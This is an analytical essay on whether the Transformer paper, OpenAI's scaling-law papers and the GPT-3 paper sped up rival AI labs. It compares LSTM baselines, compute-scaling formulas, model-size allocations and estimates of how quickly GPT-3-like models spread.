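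Other estimates imply somewhat shorter waits. Gundlach and colleagues cite Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), who put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50 for training runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Estimate | Compute-equivalent gain | Wait at 4.1-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, from two years of progress | 8 | 18 months |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20 to 50 | 25 to 33 months |
| Ho and colleagues, as Gundlach and colleagues cite them | 60 | 35 months |
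| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 compute | 77 | 37 months |

Without the paper, OpenAI would have been delayed by at most three years. The delay would have been that long only if OpenAI had learned of nothing better than a plain LSTM until mid-2020. Facebook's convolutional translator was already better for some purposes, and many people were looking for further improvements.

The ceiling depends on compute budgets growing as fast as they did, and the Transformer was part of the reason for that growth. Ho and colleagues find that compute for language models began growing faster around 2018, just after labs had adopted the Transformer, which could make use of the extra compute. If budgets had only doubled each year, an LSTM would have needed more than six years to close a 77-fold gap, and someone would almost certainly have rediscovered the Transformer before then.

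### Problems with the LSTM baseline

The models in this experiment were tiny and not very good. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200, so extrapolating to serious language models is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they considered, including the Transformer, had raised efficiency 3,360-fold over the LSTM by 2023. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, that total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their abstract at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML gives the total as 6,930. The compute of 2017 is much closer to the range they measured, so the 77 should be less uncertain than these totals, but it is still an extrapolation.

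They compared the Transformer with a single-layer LSTM, which is a more obvious complaint. But two-layer LSTMs performed worse at every size they tried and improved more slowly with compute. They also improved on the standard 2017 LSTM recipe by leaving out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In a test on one small LSTM, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

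The lack of attention in the experiment's LSTM is a more serious problem. As Christiano pointed out, researchers in 2017 were already combining LSTMs with attention, so a rival's realistic fallback was stronger than the plain LSTM tested here. Daniluk and colleagues found that attention had helped language modelling far less than translation. Adding it would probably have closed some of the 77-fold gap, but it is hard to say how much.

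The length of the passages biases the comparison the other way. Each was only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly after the first hundred or so. With passages as long as those GPT-2 trained on, the Transformer's lead might well have been larger. (The training of the LSTM passed corrections back through only 32 steps at a time, which was ordinary practice but can't have helped it learn long-range connections.)

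### Recurrent networks after 2017

Recurrent networks have improved a great deal since then, so OpenAI could perhaps have built GPT on one of them instead. In 2019 Stephen Merity added a single attention operation to a recurrent network and trained it on one GPU in under 24 hours. It nearly matched the best results of the time, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Language Modeling on One GPU*. This is roughly the hybrid that Christiano had in mind, and it did much better than the reputation of LSTMs would suggest. But Merity built it to run on a personal computer, so we can't tell from it how such a network would have performed at the size of GPT-3.

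More recent designs have also removed the main obstacle to training recurrent networks quickly. The steps of an LSTM can't run in parallel because each update depends nonlinearly on the previous hidden state. If the update is linear in the previous state, many steps can be combined and computed in parallel. Albert Gu and Tri Dao (2023) used this approach in *Mamba* and reported that their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

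By 2025 recurrent networks had caught up with Transformers in some comparisons. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Maximilian Beck, Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues trained a redesigned LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and found that it reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. The team wasn't neutral, since it included Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that a model with mostly recurrent-style layers beat a pure attention model trained in the same way, though it still used full attention in one of every four layers. Research on recurrent networks continues, and Branwen's *‘RNN’ directory*, a reading list that includes the Moonshot paper, runs into 2026.

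The 77-fold gap compares the Transformer with the LSTM of 2017, not with every possible recurrent network. This doesn't mean that researchers were about to find a good substitute. *Mamba* appeared six and a half years after the Transformer paper, and its authors could learn from years of work on large Transformers.

Almost everyone stopped working on recurrent networks once the Transformer was available, and without it they would have kept going. The idea behind parallel recurrence already existed. In *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), James Bradbury, Stephen Merity and colleagues simplified the recurrent step so much that their network ran up to 16 times as fast as an LSTM. With a few more years of work from the whole field, something like Mamba might have arrived well before 2023.

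Convolutions were another way forward. Felix Wu, Angela Fan and colleagues, some of them from the Facebook group behind the 2017 translator, published *Pay Less Attention with Lightweight and Dynamic Convolutions* in January 2019. Their network beat strong Transformers on English-to-German translation. They started from the Transformer's layout and replaced its self-attention, so this wasn't an independent route. Still, the result makes Branwen's prediction of "nothing" hard to believe, at least for translation.

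### How long OpenAI might have waited

Growing compute budgets would have made the Transformer harder to miss. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) makes this argument by imagining that nobody had found the Transformer by 2026. With 2026 levels of compute, even a terrible first attempt might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers would hardly overlook a gain that large. Forethought concludes that holding back such a discovery for very long is probably impossible.

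The argument is convincing for 2026 but less so for 2018. At the scale of 2018, the Transformer's advantage would have been much smaller, so a clumsy first attempt might have lost to a carefully tuned LSTM. Somebody also has to try the idea before anyone can see its advantage. Nearly three years passed between Bahdanau's attention paper and a translation model that used neither recurrence nor convolution, even though many groups were working on attention throughout.

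Without the paper, it seems most likely that others would have found the Transformer six months to two years later. A shorter delay would have required another group to be nearly finished already, and there is no sign of one in the published work. For the delay to be longer, Facebook, Google's other competitors and the universities would all have had to miss a combination of published parts while their growing budgets made it more valuable. This range is a judgement, and hindsight may have made it too short.

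OpenAI would also have needed the other group to publish. If that group had been as secretive as Google is in this scenario, OpenAI would have kept waiting. But Facebook was publishing its translation research and code in 2017, and university researchers had strong reasons to publish their work, so a second discovery would probably have reached OpenAI within a few months.

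## Did OpenAI's scaling-law papers tell rivals anything new?

The Transformer let labs train far larger language models than before, but they still had to decide whether the results would be worth the money. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published formulas that labs could use to estimate how well a model would perform before training it. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published the basic finding more than two years earlier, and no race to build giant language models had followed.

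### What OpenAI measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network hardly mattered: changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss. Size, data and compute mattered a great deal, and each followed a power law. For compute, the formula is

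L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%. The formulas for model size and data have the same form but different exponents.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss when it doubles | Fall in loss when it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
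| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The first two rows apply only if nothing else limits the model's performance. By the compute formula, a lab needs about a million times as much compute to halve its model's loss. Kaplan and colleagues suspected that small, smooth improvements in loss could hide large changes in what a model can do, but they left that for others to investigate.

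Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. In their fits, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later restated this as a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data for every tenfold increase in compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd next to the table, where extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. Kaplan and colleagues explained that larger models learn more from each token. They concluded that reaching a given loss takes the least compute when a very large model is trained and stopped early, while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

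In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the work to images, video, images paired with text, and mathematics problems. Power laws held in every field once they added a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can avoid. Models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect at predicting images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The best model size grew with compute in every field, with an exponent of about 0.7, so they repeated the advice to spend most of a compute budget on larger models. This made the Kaplan allocation look like a general law, but it wasn't an independent check, because seven of the ten people who wrote the January paper also wrote this one.

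### What was already public

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (December 2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues had reported power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on subsets of standard datasets, starting at 0.1% of the whole or less and roughly doubling each time, and searched for the best model at each size. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. For models that predict words, the loss fell as a power law in dataset size, with an exponent of 0.066. They also pointed out that such curves could project how much compute a given accuracy would require, which is the main thing a lab would want from a scaling law.

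Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, came closer still. Four months before OpenAI's paper, this group, based mainly at MIT, proposed one formula for both model size and data:

error = a / nᵅ + b / mᵝ + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. A further adjustment covers very small models and datasets. They predicted full-scale results with an average error below 5%, using networks with a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. DeepMind later used a formula of the same form for Chinchilla.

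Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that a study with similar predictions, by the same MIT-led group, appeared after they had finished their own. This is good evidence that the two groups reached the result independently. If OpenAI had not published its paper, its rivals could still have read in 2019 that loss depends predictably on model size and data.

OpenAI's own work may have drawn on Baidu's. Dario Amodei, who guided the January 2020 paper, had earlier been lead author of a Baidu paper in which speech-recognition errors fell as a power law with more training data. Heewoo Jun is an author of both Baidu's 2017 study and OpenAI's October 2020 paper. Kaplan, a physicist, remembers "just sort of asking the dumbest possible question", as quoted in *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*. If the question was that simple, it's less surprising that other groups were asking it too.

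OpenAI's papers mostly extended earlier work to larger models and made the results easier to use. Baidu had tested recurrent language models, and the largest language model in the MIT-led study had only 41 million parameters. OpenAI's results covered Transformers with up to 1.5 billion. OpenAI also included compute in its formula, so a lab could start with its compute budget and calculate a model size and an expected loss. Nobody had published such a method for large language models before, although the part about model size turned out to be wrong.

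### Why the earlier papers started no race

Baidu's researchers used their curves to forecast the data, model size and training time that a much better language model would need. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) set a target close to the estimated limit for English text. Reaching it would require 77 billion words and a model with 23.8 billion parameters, and one pass through the text would take about 84 years on one chip. Using a more efficient network and 2,048 chips cut the estimate to about a week.

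One pass through the training data would take about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-3 later used, and a large company could have afforded it. But the forecast was written for hardware designers, and its main recommendation was that they build chips with more memory for recurrent networks. It gave managers little idea of what they could do with such a model.

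The same kind of forecast could even discourage a lab, because a lab that can predict the cost of the next improvement may well decide that it is too high. In July 2020, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* also tied progress to growing compute, and concluded that the requirements would soon become "technically and economically prohibitive".

GPT-2 gave people a reason to pay for scaling. When the investment firm a16z asked Amodei, who co-wrote the scaling-law paper, what had made him so confident that scaling would keep working, he named GPT-2. So a working model seems to have convinced him before the formulas existed. A rival that had only the formulas had less evidence that scaling would keep working.

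### How a forecast can release money

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the best account of how scaling laws could speed up rivals. It came from Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models. A lab can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the budget it is considering. Its managers then know roughly what loss the large model will reach before they pay for it, while the results of most research projects are harder to predict. They add that this may make the spending easier to justify inside large institutions.

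Suppose a large model would cost $10 million to train and be worth $30 million if it worked and nothing if it didn't. Managers who think it has a one-in-four chance of working expect to lose $2.5 million, so they turn it down. If a scaling curve raises their estimate to one in two, they expect to gain $5 million and approve it. The lab then starts the project sooner than it would have without the curve, even though the technology is the same.

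The forecasts were good. Going by the reported settings, GPT-3 used more than 250 times the compute of Kaplan and colleagues' largest standard run. Their formula gives GPT-3 a loss of roughly 1.8, while Henighan and colleagues' later language curve, which includes GPT-3's own results, gives 1.73. The two curves come from different test texts, so the comparison is rough, but the exponent barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.048.

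A rival reading the paper in January 2020 couldn't know this, however, and Kaplan and colleagues gave it reasons for doubt. They had no theory to explain the power laws. They also noticed that two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other. Under their advice the training data grows so slowly that, beyond a certain scale, the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. They placed this point at around 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is less than three times GPT-3's compute, so the trend might have failed at just about the scale where a rival would have had to bet on it. (With hindsight, the contradiction may also have been a hint that the allocation gave too little weight to data.)

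The forecast also covers only the loss, and Ganguli and colleagues stress that particular abilities can appear abruptly. GPT-3-style models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, but the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. A manager couldn't use a scaling law to tell whether a model would be able to do a specific, profitable job. It took a large model to show that a lower loss was useful, and OpenAI published results from one four months later.

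### Did rivals act on the papers?

Ganguli and colleagues say that many institutions started building large models because of the predictability of scaling laws, and because such models could be built into profitable products like search engines. But they infer this from the incentives and a timeline of announcements, without testimony from the labs concerned. Several of Ganguli's team had also co-written the scaling-law papers, so they were judging the importance of their own work. Their timeline shows a spike in large models about a year after GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper came out only four months after the first scaling-law paper, so the timing can't show which of them prompted the spike.

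Baidu's history is evidence that OpenAI's scaling-law papers did not have a large effect on rivals. Baidu researchers showed in 2017 that scaling was predictable, yet Ernie 3.0 Titan, the Baidu model on the timeline, dates from 2021, after GPT-3. Knowing about power laws was not enough to make Baidu build a giant language model.

Hoffmann and colleagues offer better evidence that the papers influenced a rival, because they worked at DeepMind. They write that after OpenAI's result "the field has been training larger and larger models". One of them, Jack Rae, was also the lead author of DeepMind's paper on Gopher, a model trained on the usual 300 billion tokens. However, they had a reason to stress the influence of OpenAI's advice, because their own paper corrected it.

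Their figures make it possible to check whether labs were following the formula or copying GPT-3. Under the Kaplan allocation, the amount of text grows slowly with compute rather than staying fixed. The last column of the table calculates that amount for each later model by starting from GPT-3 and applying the exponent of 0.27 to the later model's compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens expected from GPT-3 and the Kaplan exponent |
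|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | (starting point) |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 340 billion |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 390 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 240 billion |

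Jurassic-1 is almost a copy of GPT-3 in both size and data, so it isn't evidence either way on whether labs used the formula. Gopher and Megatron-Turing are more informative. Scaling up from GPT-3 by the formula would have required more text than GPT-3 used, but Gopher used the same amount and Megatron-Turing used less. That looks more like imitating GPT-3 and using the extra compute only to make the model larger. Gopher used only slightly less text than the formula called for, though, and a shortage of good text or a preference for round numbers could explain the difference. A lab could also have taken the general idea that size matters most from the scaling-law paper and copied the number of tokens from GPT-3.

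Even if a rival's model fit the formula perfectly, that wouldn't prove the rival had learned from the scaling-law papers, because OpenAI also made GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the Kaplan allocation as having led to GPT-3. If so, a rival that copied GPT-3 was following that allocation indirectly, and would have done so even if OpenAI had never published the scaling laws.

### What the wrong advice cost

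Chinchilla's win over Gopher showed that labs following the Kaplan allocation wasted computation. Some of the waste came after training, since a model with four times the parameters needs about four times the computation for each word it generates. Larger models also need more chips and engineering to train at all, which must have been hardest on smaller labs.

Whether publishing the Kaplan allocation slowed rivals down depends on what they would have done without it. A 2017 Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size for predicting words grew more slowly than the dataset, so doubling the model went with about 2.7 times as much text. Doubling the model goes with only 1.3 times as much text under the Kaplan allocation, and twice as much under DeepMind's correction. Baidu's team was looking for the model that best fitted a given dataset, not the best way to divide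 a compute budget, but a lab that had only their paper would hardly have concluded that it could skimp on text.

Common practice before 2020 also leaned towards training smaller models for a long time. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their approach needed 65% less compute than training a model until it had almost stopped improving. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.9, or at most eight months if budgets grow 5-fold a year. The real gain was probably smaller, because the estimate comes from the same fits that produced the faulty allocation. But DeepMind agreed that a lab shouldn't train a large model to its lowest possible loss. The advice therefore reduced the compute wasted on training models for too long, but its faulty allocation also wasted compute, and it isn't clear which waste was larger.

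OpenAI may have dropped its own advice to enlarge models before its rivals did. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a forum post written a week after the Chinchilla paper, argues that DeepMind's findings matched choices OpenAI had been making for about a year. This is an outsider's reading, and OpenAI could have had other reasons to stop enlarging its models, such as the cost of running them. If the post is right, rivals spent part of 2021 following a public recommendation that OpenAI no longer trusted.

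The scaling-law papers could have both sped up and slowed down the same lab. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that managers approved a large model six months sooner because of the papers' forecast, but the recommended split of compute between model size and data doubled the compute the model needed. If the lab's compute grew 5-fold a year, the doubling would take about five months, leaving the lab one month ahead. On their own, the papers probably brought rivals' large models forward by a few months at most, because the predictability of scaling was already public, the most original part of the advice was mistaken, and GPT-3 soon gave rivals a much more persuasive reason to spend. A lab that followed the recommended split literally may have lost time overall.

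## How much did the GPT-3 paper speed up other labs?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Two years later, eight other companies or partnerships had built language models of similar scale. The paper contained little new technique for them to copy, so it must have sped them up mainly by changing their minds about what was worth building. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the main attempt to quantify this effect, estimates that GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier based the estimate on comments from three researchers and trends in training compute.

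### What the paper showed

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead put a few examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues. For translation, they could write several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then one more English sentence. GPT-3 would continue the pattern by writing the French, without any change to its parameters. They called this few-shot learning and usually gave 10 to 100 examples, about as many as would fit into GPT-3's input of 2,048 tokens.

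GPT-2 could do a little of this, but badly. On CoQA, a test in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 scored 85. On trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with more, comparable to the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. It still did poorly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

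OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models generally gained more from the examples in the prompt. A sceptical rival could have checked much of this trend with far less compute than the full model took. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the 13-billion-parameter version used only about 7% as much.

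*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where specialists found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected much larger models to do better still.

### Predictions that nobody would follow

Gwern Branwen was more impressed by GPT-3 than almost anyone, but he doubted that it would start an arms race. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he argued that OpenAI's competitors had the money and hardware but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He thought that Google's researchers were too interested in short-term practical results, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with a separate algorithm for each brain function.

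The public record supported him at first. On 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, he noted that nobody had announced a model with more than 17 billion parameters, the size of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had held the record before GPT-3. (He was counting only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Models that use a small part at a time are far cheaper to train at a given size.)

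Others thought rival labs would scale up anyway. In an online discussion that August, one of Branwen's critics pointed out that Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and that Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. In the critic's view, such companies didn't need a theory about scaling, because larger models worked better. The critic still expected them to take up to "a handful of years" longer than a lab that scaled up on purpose.

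That is a much bigger gap than Cottier's six months, but the two were discussing what would have happened if OpenAI had never scaled up its models. If OpenAI had built GPT-3 and kept it secret, its employees would still have known that it worked, and some would have taken that knowledge to other labs.

Branwen was wrong about DeepMind. It trained Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, starting within weeks of his October count. DeepMind didn't announce the model for another year. GPT-3 was still the largest known dense language model in March 2021, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Branwen's essay now has an editor's note from October 2025 that reads "Roughly, yes" beside its question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race.

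### Who followed, and when

Cottier counts a model as GPT-3-like if it is dense, predicts text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. The table lists the models after GPT-3 that he identified as meeting this definition, plus Huawei's PanGu-α, which used too little compute to qualify. He estimated most of the training end dates.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
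| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 billion | October 2020 | April 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 billion | May 2021 | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | June 2021 | August 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | July 2021 | October 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 billion | July 2021 | October 2021 |
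| LaMDA (base model) | Google | 137 billion | By September 2021 | September 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | September 2021 | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | November 2021 | April 2022 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | By March 2022 | March 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | May 2022 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | July 2022 |
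| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and partners | 130 billion | By August 2022 | August 2022 |

Six of these models finished training between about May and November 2021. That is roughly the timing we would expect if GPT-3 had persuaded their developers, and they then needed about a year to find the money, chips and staff. But the price of training also fell quickly. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI $12 million, while Meta's replica cost $1.7 million two years later, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips were much better. Some of these models would probably have appeared in 2021 or 2022 just because they had become affordable.

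The South Korean internet company Naver is one of the clearer cases of a company changing its plans. Jung-woo Ha, the head of its AI lab, says it began to focus on investing in very large models in the second half of 2020, according to Naver. The company also reports that its new supercomputer started work in October 2020 and that it prepared 560 billion tokens of Korean text for HyperCLOVA. Its researchers described an 82-billion-parameter version as a Korean variant of GPT-3, so the design almost certainly came from GPT-3. It is less clear whether Naver would have bought the supercomputer without GPT-3. Cottier was only 50% confident that the full HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3, because estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by a factor of ten.

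Chinese labs also measured their models against GPT-3. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, by the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023), covers 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and draws on interviews with researchers at leading labs. The earliest of the language models, released in December 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters and used about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Less than five months later, PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Alibaba planned to train its large model, PLUG, for 120 days but stopped after 35.

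In October 2021, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 surpassed GPT-3 in both size and compute. Inspur's researchers reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan 1.0 and 3,650 for GPT-3. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about as much compute as GPT-3.

Chinese labs matched GPT-3's parameter count in under a year and its compute somewhat later. Anyone could copy the parameter count from the paper, but Ding and Xiao found evidence that a shortage of compute held back the performance of some of the Chinese models. They also report that OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China made people there worry about being shut out, which gave Chinese companies a further reason to build their own models. Their study surveys what Chinese labs built, so we can't tell from it when those labs would have built these models without GPT-3.

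### Was GPT-3 eleven months early?

Cottier started by asking when people should have expected a model like GPT-3, given the trends just before it appeared. He made three estimates and averaged them.

For the first, he extended several trends in training compute until they reached GPT-3's level of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The trends reached that level at widely different dates, so he weighted them by how relevant he thought each one was.

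| Trend | Yearly growth in compute | GPT-3's level reached | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 6-fold | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent years | 13-fold | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All AI models, whole deep-learning era | Not stated | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large AI models | 2-fold | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
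| All AI models, recent years | 2.5-fold | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months. Cottier recognised a problem with this figure, because the trend lines mostly describe typical models, while GPT-3 was a record attempt by a leading lab. Models with about ten times the compute of the trend were common, so he also estimated when the language trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. That date was late July 2020, only two months after the paper.

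The third estimate came from one researcher, who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. This person thought that GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier" than they would have gone otherwise. Cottier entered it as 12 months. He gave the three estimates weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

He rounded this to 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17.

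The trend that pointed to 2026 affects the result more than it should. Cottier excluded its 75-month figure as an outlier when he calculated how much the trends varied, but he included it in the average. Without it, the first estimate drops from 25 months to 19, and the total drops from 11 months to about 9.

Cottier's interval is also too narrow. He gave each of the three estimates a margin of ten months either way, which is one standard deviation of the trend results without the outlier. If errors follow a bell curve, one standard deviation covers about 68% of cases, and a 90% interval needs a margin of over 16 months. Correcting this widens the final interval to roughly 1 to 21 months. Cottier noted that his interval should also be wider because the first two estimates use the same data and are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

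The two-month estimate gets half the weight, and it depends on Cottier's judgment of what counted as a normal distance above the trend. A different choice would have changed the estimate a lot. GPT-3 wasn't an unprecedented leap, since Google's 2016 translation system had used about 350 times the trend level of compute at the time. Before GPT-3, Google had also trained Meena, a chatbot announced in January 2020, with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute.

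Model size gives a cruder check on his result. The largest Transformer language models grew from GPT-1's 117 million parameters in June 2018 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020, about tenfold every nine months. At that pace, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared around the end of November 2020, six months after GPT-3 did. This estimate rests on only two models, but it suggests that GPT-3 was probably early by months rather than years.

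Even a perfect answer to Cottier's question wouldn't give us the counterfactual speed-up. We can use a trend to predict roughly when somebody will train a model of a certain size, but not whether DeepMind or Google in particular would have done so, or how much sooner they acted because they had heard of GPT-3.

### From eleven months to six

Cottier started his estimate of the speed-up at the 11 months and then adjusted it by judgement. He lowered the estimate to six months because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 hadn't been surprising, and because leading labs had been taking more interest in large language models since 2018. He widened the interval to 1 to 18 months because, he says, he knew almost nothing about Google's and DeepMind's plans at the time.

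His best source on DeepMind was Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper. Irving said that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, well before GPT-3 became public. DeepMind wanted to use the models in research on communicating with AI systems and aligning them with human intentions. But he said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". He didn't make clear whether the push came from the paper, the publicity that followed or what people at DeepMind had heard privately.

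Irving had come to DeepMind from OpenAI, so DeepMind may have picked up some of OpenAI's confidence in scaling by hiring him, months before the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers came out. DeepMind would have known whatever it learned from him even if OpenAI had published nothing.

Gopher's dates don't settle whether DeepMind began the project because of GPT-3 or was already working towards a larger model. Training started in November, more than five months after the GPT-3 paper came out in May. Meta later needed only about 78 days to prepare and train its replica of GPT-3, though with better chips and more public software. An experienced team at DeepMind could therefore have read the paper, decided to build something bigger and begun training by November. It could equally have been working towards such a model already, with GPT-3 helping it get a larger share of the company's computers. The Gopher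 paper describes the model as inspired by GPT-3, and Irving's account suggests that the project was already under way but got more support. GPT-3 seems more likely to have sped DeepMind up by a few months than by a year.

For Google, Cottier relied on Iulia Turc, a former software engineer there who had worked with BERT-type models. She didn't think GPT-3 had surprised researchers at the cutting edge, though she found it "impressive from an engineering point of view". She thought somebody would inevitably have reached the same scale, but wouldn't guess when. She said Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but she didn't know whether it would have made such a model a priority.

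Cottier treated the first of these remarks as evidence for a smaller speed-up, but the others suggest a larger one. If Google could have built GPT-3 and hadn't bothered, it only needed to change its priorities, and GPT-3 was well suited to prompt that change. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* likewise concludes that both labs already had the engineers, data and computers, but were held back by not realising how useful such models were or how predictably they improved.

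Google took longer than DeepMind to clearly surpass GPT-3. Cottier estimates that it finished PaLM, its first model to do so, 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. Google may have exceeded GPT-3's training compute a little earlier with its 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model, but sources disagree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* lists LaMDA with 674 billion training tokens and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while DeepMind's Chinchilla paper lists only 168 billion tokens, which would put it at less than half of GPT-3's compute. Either way, the lag doesn't show whether GPT-3 sped Google up. GPT-3 may have made little impression there, or Google might have taken even longer without it.

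Cottier also noted that no developer announced a comparable model for a year after GPT-3, which is more than enough time to build one. He argued that if another lab had been close to the same result in May 2020, it would probably have published by the end of that year. He thought it less than 50% likely that a lab had a similar model almost ready and held it back to avoid looking like an imitator. Gopher weakens this argument, since it existed for a year before anyone outside the lab heard of it. But Gopher was finished seven months after GPT-3 became public, and no evidence has emerged of a comparable model that was ready sooner.

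From this he concluded that, if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, another developer would have discovered one or the other in about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He used the same number for the speed-up at DeepMind and Google, but the time until another developer's discovery can differ from the speed-up at a particular lab. If DeepMind had made the discovery in secret, for example, Google would still have had to wait.

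### Labs that couldn't afford it, and labs that needed proof

Google and DeepMind could already afford to train such a model, but most groups couldn't. Cottier concluded that limited access to compute, more than a shortage of skilled staff, was the main obstacle to the spread of GPT-3-like models. Every successful developer he studied had roughly $1 million to $10 million available for compute. He estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, though his interval for that ratio runs from 3 to 81. He was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built a GPT-3-like model alone in the first two years after GPT-3.

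EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, was founded to replicate GPT-3, but it never got enough chips to attempt a full replication. Using free computing time from a cloud company, it had trained a 20-billion-parameter model by January 2022 with about 30% of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did most of the work, put the chance that the team had the skills for a full replication at 40 to 50%. If OpenAI had published the paper a year later, the group would have had less practice, but it would have been no further from building a full-sized replica.

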